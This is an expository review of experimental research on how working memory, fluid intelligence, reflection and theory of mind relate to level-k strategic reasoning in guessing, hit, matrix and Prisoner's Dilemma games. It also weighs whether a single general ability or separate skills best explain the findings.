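In *Three very simple games and what it takes to solve them*, Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnicky (2009) asked people to explain their reasoning in guessing games with a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the others do. About a third described reasoning that fitted this solution, and all of them made the dominant choice. Nearly two-thirds reasoned in some other way, but a quarter of them made the dominant choice too. So about a third of the correct choices came from people whose reasoning was wrong.

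People were more likely to reason wrongly if they had poorer working memory, had less intrinsic motivation or were less inclined to think before acting. Their mistakes came mainly from misunderstanding how the payoffs worked. This suggests that memory plays a different role from the one in the level-k account, because someone who misunderstands a game will fail at the first step, however many further steps they could hold in mind.

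Correlations like these can't show that memory itself matters, because people with good memories also tend to do well on intelligence tests and may differ in other ways. Several researchers have therefore imposed a "cognitive load" by making people remember something while they play.

### A seven-digit number

Carpenter and colleagues repeated their laboratory experiment with 54 new students, who memorised a random seven-digit number after the Raven's test and before the games. They earned an extra $5 if they recalled it at the end, and 83 percent did. The table compares them with the 64 students who played the same games without a number to remember.

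| Measure | No number | Seven-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Won Hit 5 | 83% | 65% |
| Won Hit 10 | 38% | 22% |
| Won Hit 15 | 36% | 20% |
| Average choice they expected from others in the beauty contest | 5.14 | 6.03 |
| Actual average choice in the beauty contest | 3.64 | 3.95 |

After controlling for sex, ethnicity and year of study, Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the load reduced students' total wins across the three hit games by about half a win. It also moved their choices in the beauty contest 0.92 further from the best response to their own expectations. The target was half the average, and the most common mistake under load was to choose a number closer to the expected average than to half of it.

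The load did not do more damage in the longer games, as would be expected if each further step of backward induction needed more memory. The share of winners fell by 18 percentage points in Hit 5 and by 16 in each of the other two games, and the odds of winning fell by between 54 and 62 percent in all three. A player of a hit game can forget 11 after working back to 7, so the memory needed may hardly grow with the number of steps. The load may instead have made it harder to find the method at all.

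The load reduced wins by 0.74 among students with high Raven's scores and by 0.26 among those with low scores, a statistically significant difference. The load therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.85 wins to 0.37, as we would expect if high scorers normally do better partly because they have more working memory.

Part of this difference arises because low scorers had fewer wins to lose. Without the load, they won about 1.15 of the three games, while high scorers won about 2. Someone who guessed until they could win in one move would average about 0.48 wins (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27). The load removed about two-fifths of the low scorers' advantage over guessing and half of the high scorers', so the gap between the groups is much smaller on this measure.

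Carpenter and colleagues' results are good but incomplete evidence for their claim of a causal link between cognitive ability and strategic reasoning. They ran the two conditions in separate sets of sessions, and first-year students made up 40 percent of one group and 17 percent of the other, although average Raven's scores were almost the same. Rehearsing a number may also distract people or make them anxious. Even if reducing people's available memory makes them play worse, ordinary differences in memory may be too small to explain much of the difference in how people play.

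### How a load changes beliefs

The load in this experiment seems to have affected both how well students reasoned and what they expected of others. Losing one step of reasoning could explain both effects. In this version of the beauty contest, choices ran from 0 to 20, so random choices average 10, a level-1 player chooses 5 and a level-2 player chooses 2.5. Suppose Anne normally expects the others to choose 5 and so chooses 2.5. If a load makes her stop one step earlier, she will choose 5 because she expects the others to average 10, even though she has learned nothing new about them.

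A load can also make Anne forget to halve the 5 she expects. She then predicts the others as well as before but replies to them less well. The most common mistake among the Middlebury students fits this failure to halve.

Because everyone in the loaded sessions had a number to remember, students may also have reasonably expected the others to reason less deeply than usual. The load raised expectations by about 1.5 among low scorers and 0.3 among high scorers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The hit games give better evidence that a load lowers capacity itself, because the best move there doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent.

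Cognitive load could even make people expect their opponent to reason more deeply, because someone who knows they are struggling may assume that the opponent is not.

### Short and long numbers

In *Cognitive Load and Strategic Sophistication*, Allred, Duffy and Smith (2014) found some signs of this among 308 Rutgers University students. Each student played ten matrix games with three options per player, a version of the 11–20 game with amounts from 1 to 10, and a beauty contest with numbers from 0 to 10. Before every game they memorised a new string of ones and zeros, alternating between three digits and nine. Testing the same students under both loads removes many of the differences between people that complicate Carpenter and colleagues' comparison.

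The memory load was mild. Students recalled 97 percent of the long strings and 99 percent of the short ones. When they had to add two two-digit numbers while remembering a string, 14 of the 308 got the sum wrong with a long string and 7 with a short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the matrix games, students also predicted what their opponent would choose. Some games were easier because the student could ignore one or two dominated options, which always paid less than another option. Students were more likely to choose the best response to their own predictions in these games, but this benefit was about a third smaller when they had to remember the long string.

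In the 1–10 game, students with the long string asked for about half a point less on average. By the usual count, they reasoned half a level more deeply. Allred and colleagues suggest that these students expected a less burdened opponent and tried to reason one step further than that opponent.

A simpler explanation is that the load may have made some students guess. In the original 11–20 game, many of the people who made very low requests said they had guessed. A random choice from 1 to 10 averages 5.5, while the equilibrium average is 8, so guessing would lower the average request and look like deeper reasoning, even though those students were reasoning less.

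Allred and colleagues told 144 of the students whether their opponent had a short or a long string. If the students were guessing, this information should have made no difference. If they were worried about a better-placed opponent, the load should have mattered only when the opponent had a short string. The load lowered requests by 0.61 when the opponent had a short string and by 0.04 when the opponent had a long one, which fits the second explanation. But the difference, 0.57, has a standard error of 0.70, so it could easily be chance.

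The beauty contest results are also hard to interpret. Among students who knew nothing about the others' strings, the long string raised guesses by about 0.6, though this was statistically significant only in an analysis of the 112 who reported their college grades. Among students who had just read that about half of the others had a long string, it lowered guesses by about 0.7. This reversal could happen if students with the long string had assumed that everybody had one and then learned that about half did not. Allred and colleagues could not check this because they did not ask for beliefs in this game.

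Grades show a clearer pattern. Students with higher grades chose lower numbers in the beauty contest, about one point lower for each additional grade point, but grades did not predict requests in the 1–10 game. CRT scores showed the same pattern among the Cologne students, who played similar games.

In the published version of their paper, Allred, Duffy and Smith (2016) conclude that the effect of cognitive load on strategic reasoning does not carry over from one class of games to another, and that load affects choices and beliefs differently. This is a fair reading, since the experiment gives no support to the idea that having less working memory available lowers a person's level of reasoning in every game.

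### Changing the cost of thinking for each player

Zhao (2020), in *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, used memory loads to test Alaoui and Penta's model, in which people weigh the effort of each further step of reasoning against its value. If a load makes thinking harder, people should reason less deeply when they carry it. They should also lower their level when their partner carries it, because they expect the partner to reason less. Neither load should raise anyone's level.

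The 111 participants at the University of California, San Diego, first had to pass a test that included calculating best responses. They then played sixteen two-person guessing games with the same partner and without feedback, while remembering either three or seven letters. The screen showed them what their partner had to remember. Zhao assigned a level to each guess and compared each person's levels between conditions.

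| Change in load | Level fell | Level stayed the same | Level rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own load rose, partner had seven letters | 40% | 50% | 11% |
| Own load rose, partner had three letters | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Partner's load rose, own load was three letters | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| Partner's load rose, own load was seven letters | 16% | 41% | 43% |

The first row fits the model well, and the third fits it weakly. In the second and fourth rows, more levels rose than fell. Zhao suggests that people with seven letters to remember may have tried harder when they saw that their partner had only three. That could explain the second row but not the fourth, where levels rose after the partner's task became harder.

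Differences between the games are a more likely problem. The conditions used guessing games with different limits and targets, and Georganas and colleagues found that the mix of levels varies widely from one such game to another. In one of Zhao's games, 84 percent of guesses counted as level 1, so hardly anyone could drop to a lower level. A change between two conditions could therefore come from the numbers in the games rather than the letters. Having people play the same games under both loads, with some starting under one load and some under the other, would have avoided this.

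Zhao's participants also played two games against a computer that always chose the equilibrium, one while remembering three letters and one while remembering seven. They reached higher levels with three letters than with seven. With three letters, 48 percent of the levels they showed against their human partner were below their level against the computer, and fewer than 20 percent were above it. With seven letters, about half matched their level against the computer and about 30 percent were below it.

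This is what we would expect if the heavier load lowered people's capacity. People with spare capacity can choose a lower level to suit their opponent, while those already at their limit have less room to adjust. But each person's limit under each load is estimated from a single guess, which is a weak measure of capacity. Someone who made a mistake against the computer would then seem to exceed their own limit in the other games.

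### Fluid intelligence in beauty contests

The load experiments interfere with memory for a few minutes, while studies of fluid intelligence, which depends partly on memory, compare people with higher and lower test scores. Burnham and others (2009) found that people with higher intelligence test scores chose lower numbers in a beauty contest. A lower number doesn't always mean more steps of reasoning or a better choice. But low numbers probably do reflect better reasoning to some extent, because Carpenter and colleagues' students with higher Raven's scores also predicted others' choices better and responded better to their own predictions.

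When people play repeatedly, those with higher Raven's test scores also learn faster. *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (Gill and Prowse, 2022) describes an experiment in which 780 students took a Raven's test and then played ten rounds of a beauty contest in fixed groups of three. The target was 70 percent of the group's average, and the students saw the results after each round. Gill and Prowse had reported in 2016 that groups with higher scores moved towards the equilibrium faster. This may reflect deeper reasoning or closer attention to what the others had just done.

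Students' Raven's scores were unrelated to their average thinking time, although students who showed higher levels took more time, as did those who won more often. The same student won less often when they took longer than usual in a similar situation. Long thinking may sometimes reflect deep reasoning and sometimes confusion, so thinking time is a poor measure of either ability or depth of reasoning.

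### Levels in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Gill and Rosokha's *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* extends the evidence to a very different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earned 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the group, if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner, so a player who defected risked losing the partner's later cooperation.

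The 394 students, at Purdue University, each picked one of ten plans for the whole repeated game instead of choosing round by round. The plans included always defecting, and cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A computer then carried out the chosen plan. The students did this 25 times with changing partners. In the first and last repeated games, they also estimated what share of the others would pick each plan.

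The estimates are needed because players at different levels can choose the same plan. When mutual cooperation pays only 32, always defecting is the best reply both to players who pick a plan at random and to players who always defect. A student who always defects is at level 1 if they expect all ten plans to be equally common, and at level 2 if they expect everybody to defect.

Gill and Rosokha counted a student as level 1 or level 2 only if the student's plan and beliefs were both close enough to those predicted for that level. They set the permitted error at about 11 percent of the possible payoff because the most students fitted exactly one of the two levels at that value.

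| Classification | First repeated game | Last repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fitted both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fitted neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The students also took an 11-question matrix test. Among those who fitted exactly one level, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of being at level 2 (p = 0.002). Since 70 percent of these classifications were level 2, the difference is noticeable but not large. When Gill and Rosokha included everyone, a higher score went with a 4.6-percentage-point higher chance of being at level 2. The general result was the same under different rules for the permitted error.

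In this design the computer carried out the students' plans, so higher scores must have been linked to what students believed or chose at the start. This rules out one common explanation for why ability matters, which is that more able people make fewer mistakes when they carry out their plans, as Proto and others found in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

It is less clear that level-2 students reasoned further. A student who expects others to defect may have worked out that a level-1 player would do so, or may just be pessimistic. In the analysis of all students, an anxiety score predicted level 2 almost as strongly as the matrix score did (4.1 points). By the last game, students had also seen 24 partners' plans in action, and the chance of being at level 2 had risen by 13 points among all students and by 22 points among those who fitted exactly one level. Much of that rise could come from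 remembering what partners had done, without extra steps of reasoning. But ability predicted level 2 about equally well in the first and last games, which suggests that learning from experience can't explain the whole link between ability and level 2.

### The wider evidence on ability

Sofianos published a review of research on cognitive ability and strategic behaviour in 2025. Gill and Rosokha list six studies of single rounds of play in which people with higher cognitive ability showed higher levels, and give Georganas and colleagues' mostly null results as the exception. The evidence for fluid intelligence in particular is weaker than this list suggests, because four of the six studies used the CRT, and in one of those four, by Brañas-Garza and others, Raven's scores did not predict levels. However, Hanaki and colleagues found that Raven's scores predicted choices better than CRT scores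 did.

According to Gill and Rosokha, Fe and others propose that ability helps people understand the situation, then form beliefs about others, and then choose well given those beliefs. This fits the results better than the idea that ability only adds steps of reasoning. The people in Rydval and colleagues' experiment mostly went wrong in understanding the payoffs, while the Middlebury students under cognitive load often went wrong at the last stage, when they had to average the choices they had marked on a chart and halve the result. A researcher who records only the final choice would assign many of these people a low level, even though they failed at different stages.

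## One ability or several

A player can show a low level of strategic reasoning because they never thought about the other players, misjudged what those players would do, or worked out the wrong reply. If all three failures depend on one general reasoning ability, people prone to one should be prone to the others. If they depend on separate skills, someone could calculate replies well and still predict other people poorly.

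### Three possible structures

In the simplest case, one general reasoning factor contributes to scores on every game and test. A score's loading is its correlation with that factor. If nothing else links two scores, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose a matrix test has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, the CRT 0.6 and two games 0.3 each. The two tests then correlate at 0.48. Each game correlates at 0.24 with the matrix test and 0.18 with the CRT, but the games correlate at only 0.09 with each other. So if there is a general factor, all the correlations should be positive but not necessarily high, and games should correlate more strongly with high-loading tests than with other games. The Middlebury survey fits this pattern, since Hit 15 and the beauty contest were only weakly related, while exam scores and the CRT predicted performance in both.

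People may instead have separate skills for noticing the strategic problem, computing the steps and predicting other people. A hit game played from a winning position mainly requires computing, while a beauty contest requires all three. These skills could be related without being the same, as sprinting and jumping are.

People may instead have task-specific skills, where they learn or invent a procedure for one kind of game that is of little use in another.

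| Structure | Correlations between games | Correlations between games and tests |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | All positive, and highest between the games that measure the factor best | The same test predicts best in every game |
| Separate skills for noticing, computing and predicting | Higher between games that need the same skill | Different tests predict best in different games |
| Task-specific skills | High within a family of games, near zero between families | Near zero, unless the test resembles the game |

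A positive correlation between people's levels in different games need not come from ability. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) compares people's levels in two kinds of auction with their levels in a version of the 11–20 game. It points out that levels should correlate whether they reflect people's own sophistication or their beliefs about their opponents' sophistication. Someone with a low opinion of other people's reasoning might play at a low level in every game. The paper treats a lack of correlation as a sign that people are not using level-k reasoning in at least one of the games. That would fit the task-specific structure, but measurement error can also hide a correlation.

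### What dissociations add

Two tests can correlate weakly and still measure the same ability. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation, and so does a sample with a narrow range of scores. For example, two tests that correlate at 0.5 in the general population will correlate at only about 0.33 among students whose scores on one of them have a standard deviation 60 percent as large. Most participants in these experiments were university students. Strong correlations can also mislead if effort raises scores on both tests.

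Researchers who want to separate two abilities therefore look for dissociations, in which a test predicts one kind of performance but not another. A single dissociation is weak evidence. Suppose tests A and B load on one general factor at 0.6 and 0.4, and games X and Y load on it at 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Test B | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A single ability produced all four correlations in the table. They differ only because test B is a weaker test than test A and game Y is noisier than game X. With 250 people, a correlation has to be about 0.12 to be statistically significant, so if the observed correlations matched the table, test A would significantly predict both games, but test B would predict only game X. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that game Y doesn't need the skill that test B measures.

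In a double dissociation, test A predicts game X but not game Y, while test B predicts game Y but not game X. A single factor can't easily produce this pattern, because if test A predicted one game 1.5 times as well as test B did, it would predict every game 1.5 times as well. To establish a double dissociation, researchers need to give the same people both tests and both games, and show that the correlations differ significantly.

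Even then, differences in difficulty could mislead them. An easy test separates weak reasoners from average ones, and a hard test separates average reasoners from strong ones. If one game is easy and the other hard, each test may predict only the game that matches its difficulty, even if performance on all of them depends on one ability. In Leipzig, the CRT did predict success only in the easier hit games.

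In the results from Ohio, the eye-gaze test and the CRT each predicted levels in only one family of games, and it was a different family for each test. Both results were too weak to establish the double dissociation they suggest.

### Reflection, memory and planning ahead

Chen and colleagues had their 293 students in Taiwan play the ring games and guessing games and take three cognitive tests: the three-question CRT, a digit-span test and a planning task without an opponent. In the planning task, the student chooses up or down, a random move follows, the student chooses again, and a second random move determines the payment. Wherever the student makes the second choice, one option is clearly better. A student who foresees taking that option should start with down, while one who treats all the final payments as equally likely will start with up.

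The table shows how many levels higher students played, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the analysis included all three tests together.

| Predictor | Ring games, computers | Guessing games, computers | Ring games, human choices | Guessing games, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra CRT answer right | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Each extra string of digits recalled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
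| Starting with down in the planning task | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Share of variation explained by all three | 10% | 18% | 6% | 16% |

In the guessing games against computers, a student with a perfect CRT score played about 1.7 levels higher than one who got every question wrong. The link with the planning task is better evidence on whether there is one ability or several. Skill at predicting people can't explain that link, because the planning task involves no other person. A procedure that suits only one kind of game can't explain it either, since a decision with random moves, a set of payoff tables and a number-guessing game look very different. A general ability or a shared skill at working through steps would explain it better. Tiredness or lack of interest across tasks could also contribute, as students did the planning task at the end of a session that lasted well over two hours.

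Memory did not predict levels in any of the four columns. Students only had to repeat digits, so the test measured storage more than the ability to manipulate information. Memory may also have a modest effect that the estimates don't rule out. In the ring games against computers, two students whose memory scores differed by four strings could plausibly differ by up to 0.4 of a level. In a separate analysis, students who solved all the guessing games against the computers did better on all three tests, including memory, than students who only avoided clearly bad guesses.

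The CRT and the planning task could measure the same ability, even though each predicted levels after the analysis had accounted for the other. Two noisy measures of one ability would produce this result, because each helps to average out the other's errors. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.4, and the ability they share has a correlation of 0.5 with a person's level. Each test then correlates at 0.32 with the level and at 0.4 with the other test. In a joint analysis, each would have a standardised effect of 0.32/1.4, or 0.23, which would be easy to detect in a study of 293 people.

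Chen and colleagues suggest that strategic reasoning may be a personal characteristic distinct from other cognitive abilities. The tests explain only 18 percent of the variation in levels, a correlation of 0.42, but this does not establish a separate ability, because measurement error lowers correlations. If the levels had a reliability of 0.6 and the combined test score one of 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.77. These reliabilities are invented, but without real ones nobody can tell whether the unexplained variation reflects a separate ability or noise.

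All three tests predicted levels slightly less well when students faced human choices. We would expect this if beliefs about other people add variation that the tests don't capture, but none of the drops is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

### Fluid intelligence and judgment

Separate skills for computing and predicting might be easiest to see in a game where taking too many steps of reasoning is a mistake. In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024) had 141 Purdue students play Gill and Prowse's repeated three-person beauty contest for five to ten rounds.

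The students then took an eleven-question matrix test and an eleven-question situational judgment test, a type of test employers have long used to select staff. Each question in the judgment test describes a difficult situation at work and offers several plausible responses. Answering well requires social skills and practical knowledge as well as logic.

Scores on the judgment and matrix tests had a correlation of 0.34, close to the 0.32 that a review covering 30,859 people found for similar tests. Gill and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests capture different aspects of cognitive skill. But the judgment scores varied surprisingly little, with an average of 7.7 out of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the test marks each question as right or wrong, and every student had the same 70 percent chance on every question, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.5.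 Much of the variation in judgment scores may therefore be noise. If the judgment test had a reliability of 0.3 and the matrix test 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.34 would imply a true correlation of 0.74.

How people play is better evidence that the tests measure different things. The next table shows the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on each test.

| Outcome | Matrix test | Judgment test |
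|---|---|---|
| Average level, each test analysed alone | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Average level, both tests together | +0.27 | +0.06 |
| Choosing zero from round 5 on, both together | +5 points | −5 points |
| Choosing too low a number from round 5 on, both together | +3 points | −3 points |

Students chose zero, the equilibrium, in 9 percent of these later rounds, and chose a number below the best reply to their opponents' actual choices in 12 percent, so effects of three to five percentage points are substantial. Students who scored higher on either test tended to reason at higher levels, though the effect of judgment was only marginally significant. But students with high matrix scores were more likely to choose too low a number, while students with good judgment were less likely to. Gill and colleagues suggest that students who understand the equilibrium may find it hard to imagine how the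 game looks to someone who doesn't, but this is a guess because they did not ask students about their beliefs.

One general factor can't explain why two positively correlated tests would predict opposite behavior, but separate skills at computing steps and at judging when other people will stop could. Gill and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence drives the level a student reaches, and that other parts of judgment explain why students with better judgment avoid choosing zero.

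The evidence for this is too weak to settle the matter. The positive link between matrix scores and choices of zero just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and it was even weaker when Gill and colleagues analysed that test alone. Judgment's small effect on levels in the joint analysis may only mean that the matrix test is a more precise measure of something both tests capture. Both effects on choosing zero were largest after rounds in which zero would have been a best reply. Choosing zero may have been reasonable in those cases, so avoiding it is not always a sign of skill.

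### Reading other people's minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Tests of it come closest to measuring directly how well someone predicts others. In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020) measured theory of mind and cognitive ability in more than 700 Spanish children aged five to twelve and found a correlation of 0.28 between the two.

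The children played a competitive game designed to prompt level-k reasoning. Both theory of mind and cognitive ability predicted level-1 play, which was also the best reply to what the other children did. According to Gill and colleagues' summary, Fe and colleagues hold that people use mainly cognitive ability to calculate a best reply and mainly theory of mind to form a belief about the opponent. We would expect both tests to matter either if the game needs two separate skills or if the tests reflect a general factor, so this result doesn't distinguish the two structures. Older children were more likely to play at level 2 when they learned that their opponent had high cognitive ability. Some children aged eight to twelve could therefore adjust to an opponent, as many adults do.

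In another game, theory of mind and age strongly predicted whether children responded to a gift according to what the giver had intended, but cognitive ability had no influence. Fe and colleagues argue that theory of mind has little to do with how kind people are, so the result probably reflects understanding more than generosity.

This is a single dissociation. For a double dissociation, the children would also have had to play a game that cognitive ability predicted and theory of mind did not, such as a hit game. The same paper may supply the other half with data on thousands of people from the Avon region of England, who were tested at age eight and followed into adulthood. Cognitive ability at eight went with higher wages in their early twenties, while theory of mind did not. But the two samples came from different countries and took different tests, and neither wages nor the responses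 to intentions that theory of mind predicted are measures of depth of reasoning.

The English data also provide evidence beyond correlations between test scores. Fe and colleagues compared areas where spending on primary schools grew at different rates and found that higher spending improved children's theory of mind but not their cognitive ability. The improvement was concentrated among children from better-off families. If the effect is real, school spending can change one skill without changing the other, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability behind both tests.

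### Learning from feedback

If skills are specific to tasks, learning to solve one kind of game should not make people better at another, and might make them worse. Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, tested this with 230 students in Milan, who played 45 matrix games against a computer that always chose the equilibrium. Participants knew only that the computer's strategy was fixed and designed to maximise its own earnings.

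Each player had three options. In one-step games, the student had an option that was best whatever the computer did. In two-step games, the computer had such an option, and the student had to identify it and choose the best reply. In three-step games, the student had an option that always paid less than another. The computer chose as if the student would avoid that option, which left the computer with one best choice, and the student had to work out that choice and choose the best reply to it.

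Students first played fifteen games of all three kinds without feedback. They also took a six-question CRT and n-back tests of working memory. The table shows how often students in the upper and lower halves on each test chose the equilibrium in these games.

| Game | Lower CRT | Higher CRT | Lower working memory | Higher working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 74% | 78% | 72% | 79% |
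| Two-step | 50% | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| Three-step | 25% | 20% | 27% | 18% |

Both tests predicted better play in the two-step games, and working memory also predicted it in the one-step games. In the three-step games, high scorers did worse than low scorers, and both groups chose correctly less often than the 33 percent expected from random choice, probably because many students were drawn to the same wrong answer. High scorers may have stopped after considering the computer's payoffs, which is enough to solve a two-step game but not a three-step one.

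Students then played fifteen games of only one kind. After each game, 159 of the 230 students saw what the computer had chosen. Finally, everyone played a new mixture of all three kinds without feedback. Students who had received no feedback earlier did not improve. Among those who had, equilibrium choices rose from 55 to 68 percent in the upper half on the CRT, but only from 49 to 51 percent in the lower half. Working memory did not predict improvement (p = 0.73).

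The n-back test predicted initial play nearly as well as the CRT did. If it were just a weaker measure of the same ability, it should also have predicted at least some of the improvement. The result is therefore better evidence for separate skills than most single dissociations. But motivation could also explain the result. Zonca and colleagues paid students for correct answers on the n-back tests but not on the CRT, and a student who thinks hard about an unpaid puzzle may also be more willing to study feedback.

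What students learned depended on which games they practised. The next table shows how often they chose the equilibrium in three-step games before and after feedback on each kind of game.

| Kind of game practised | Lower CRT | Higher CRT |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 30% to 34% | 19% to 61% |
| Two-step | 23% to 25% | 24% to 11% |
| Three-step | 24% to 33% | 19% to 77% |

Among high scorers, practice on one-step games, the easiest, greatly improved play in three-step games, the hardest, while practice on two-step games made it worse. The reason can be seen in the order in which students clicked on payoffs to reveal them. Solving a one-step or three-step game starts with comparing one's own options to find the best or worst, while solving a two-step game starts with the computer's payoffs. After practising two-step games, high scorers looked through the computer's payoffs first in 70 percent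 of all games, up from 30 percent, and they did so regardless of the kind of game.

These students had learned a procedure and applied it even where it failed, which supports the task-specific structure. But they were also the students with high CRT scores, and they learned whatever procedure the feedback rewarded. That points to a broader ability to learn. As in the hit games, general ability may help people find a procedure, while experience determines which one they find.

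### Which structure fits best

The evidence fits separate but positively correlated skills for noticing, computing and predicting better than it fits a single general ability or purely task-specific skills. If skills were purely task-specific, performance on a planning task without an opponent wouldn't predict levels of strategic reasoning in two unrelated games, and success in hit games wouldn't predict success in the dirty-faces game. A single ability can't easily explain why matrix scores and judgment have opposite effects in the beauty contest, or why reflection predicts learning but working memory does not.

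The general factor still explains a good deal. Almost all the tests correlate positively with each other. Reviewing the wider field in *Intelligence in Experimental Economics*, Sofianos (2025) finds that more intelligent people tend to play closer to equilibrium, and that several studies link cognitive ability to errors. Part of what the tests share may therefore be carefulness, which would help with any task. Computing and predicting also overlap. The Middlebury students with higher Raven's scores predicted others' choices better, and *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* reports that matrix scores modestly predicted how accurate students' beliefs were by the last game.

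The three skills do not match the available tests very well. The CRT probably measures some computing skill as well as whether people notice a strategic problem. If it mainly measured noticing, it should matter less once the instructions have drawn attention to how the opponent thinks. But in Taiwan, it predicted levels at least as well against computers whose reasoning the instructions described in detail. Its link with success in hit games also suggests that it doesn't mainly measure noticing. Working memory should be central to computing, yet digit span did not predict levels in Taiwan or Ohio.

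None of these experiments gave the same people good tests of all three skills and several kinds of game, so the evidence for this structure comes partly from comparing different groups. The structure also leaves out what people have recently learned. In Milan, students with similarly high CRT scores solved between 11 and 77 percent of the three-step games, depending on which games they had just practised.
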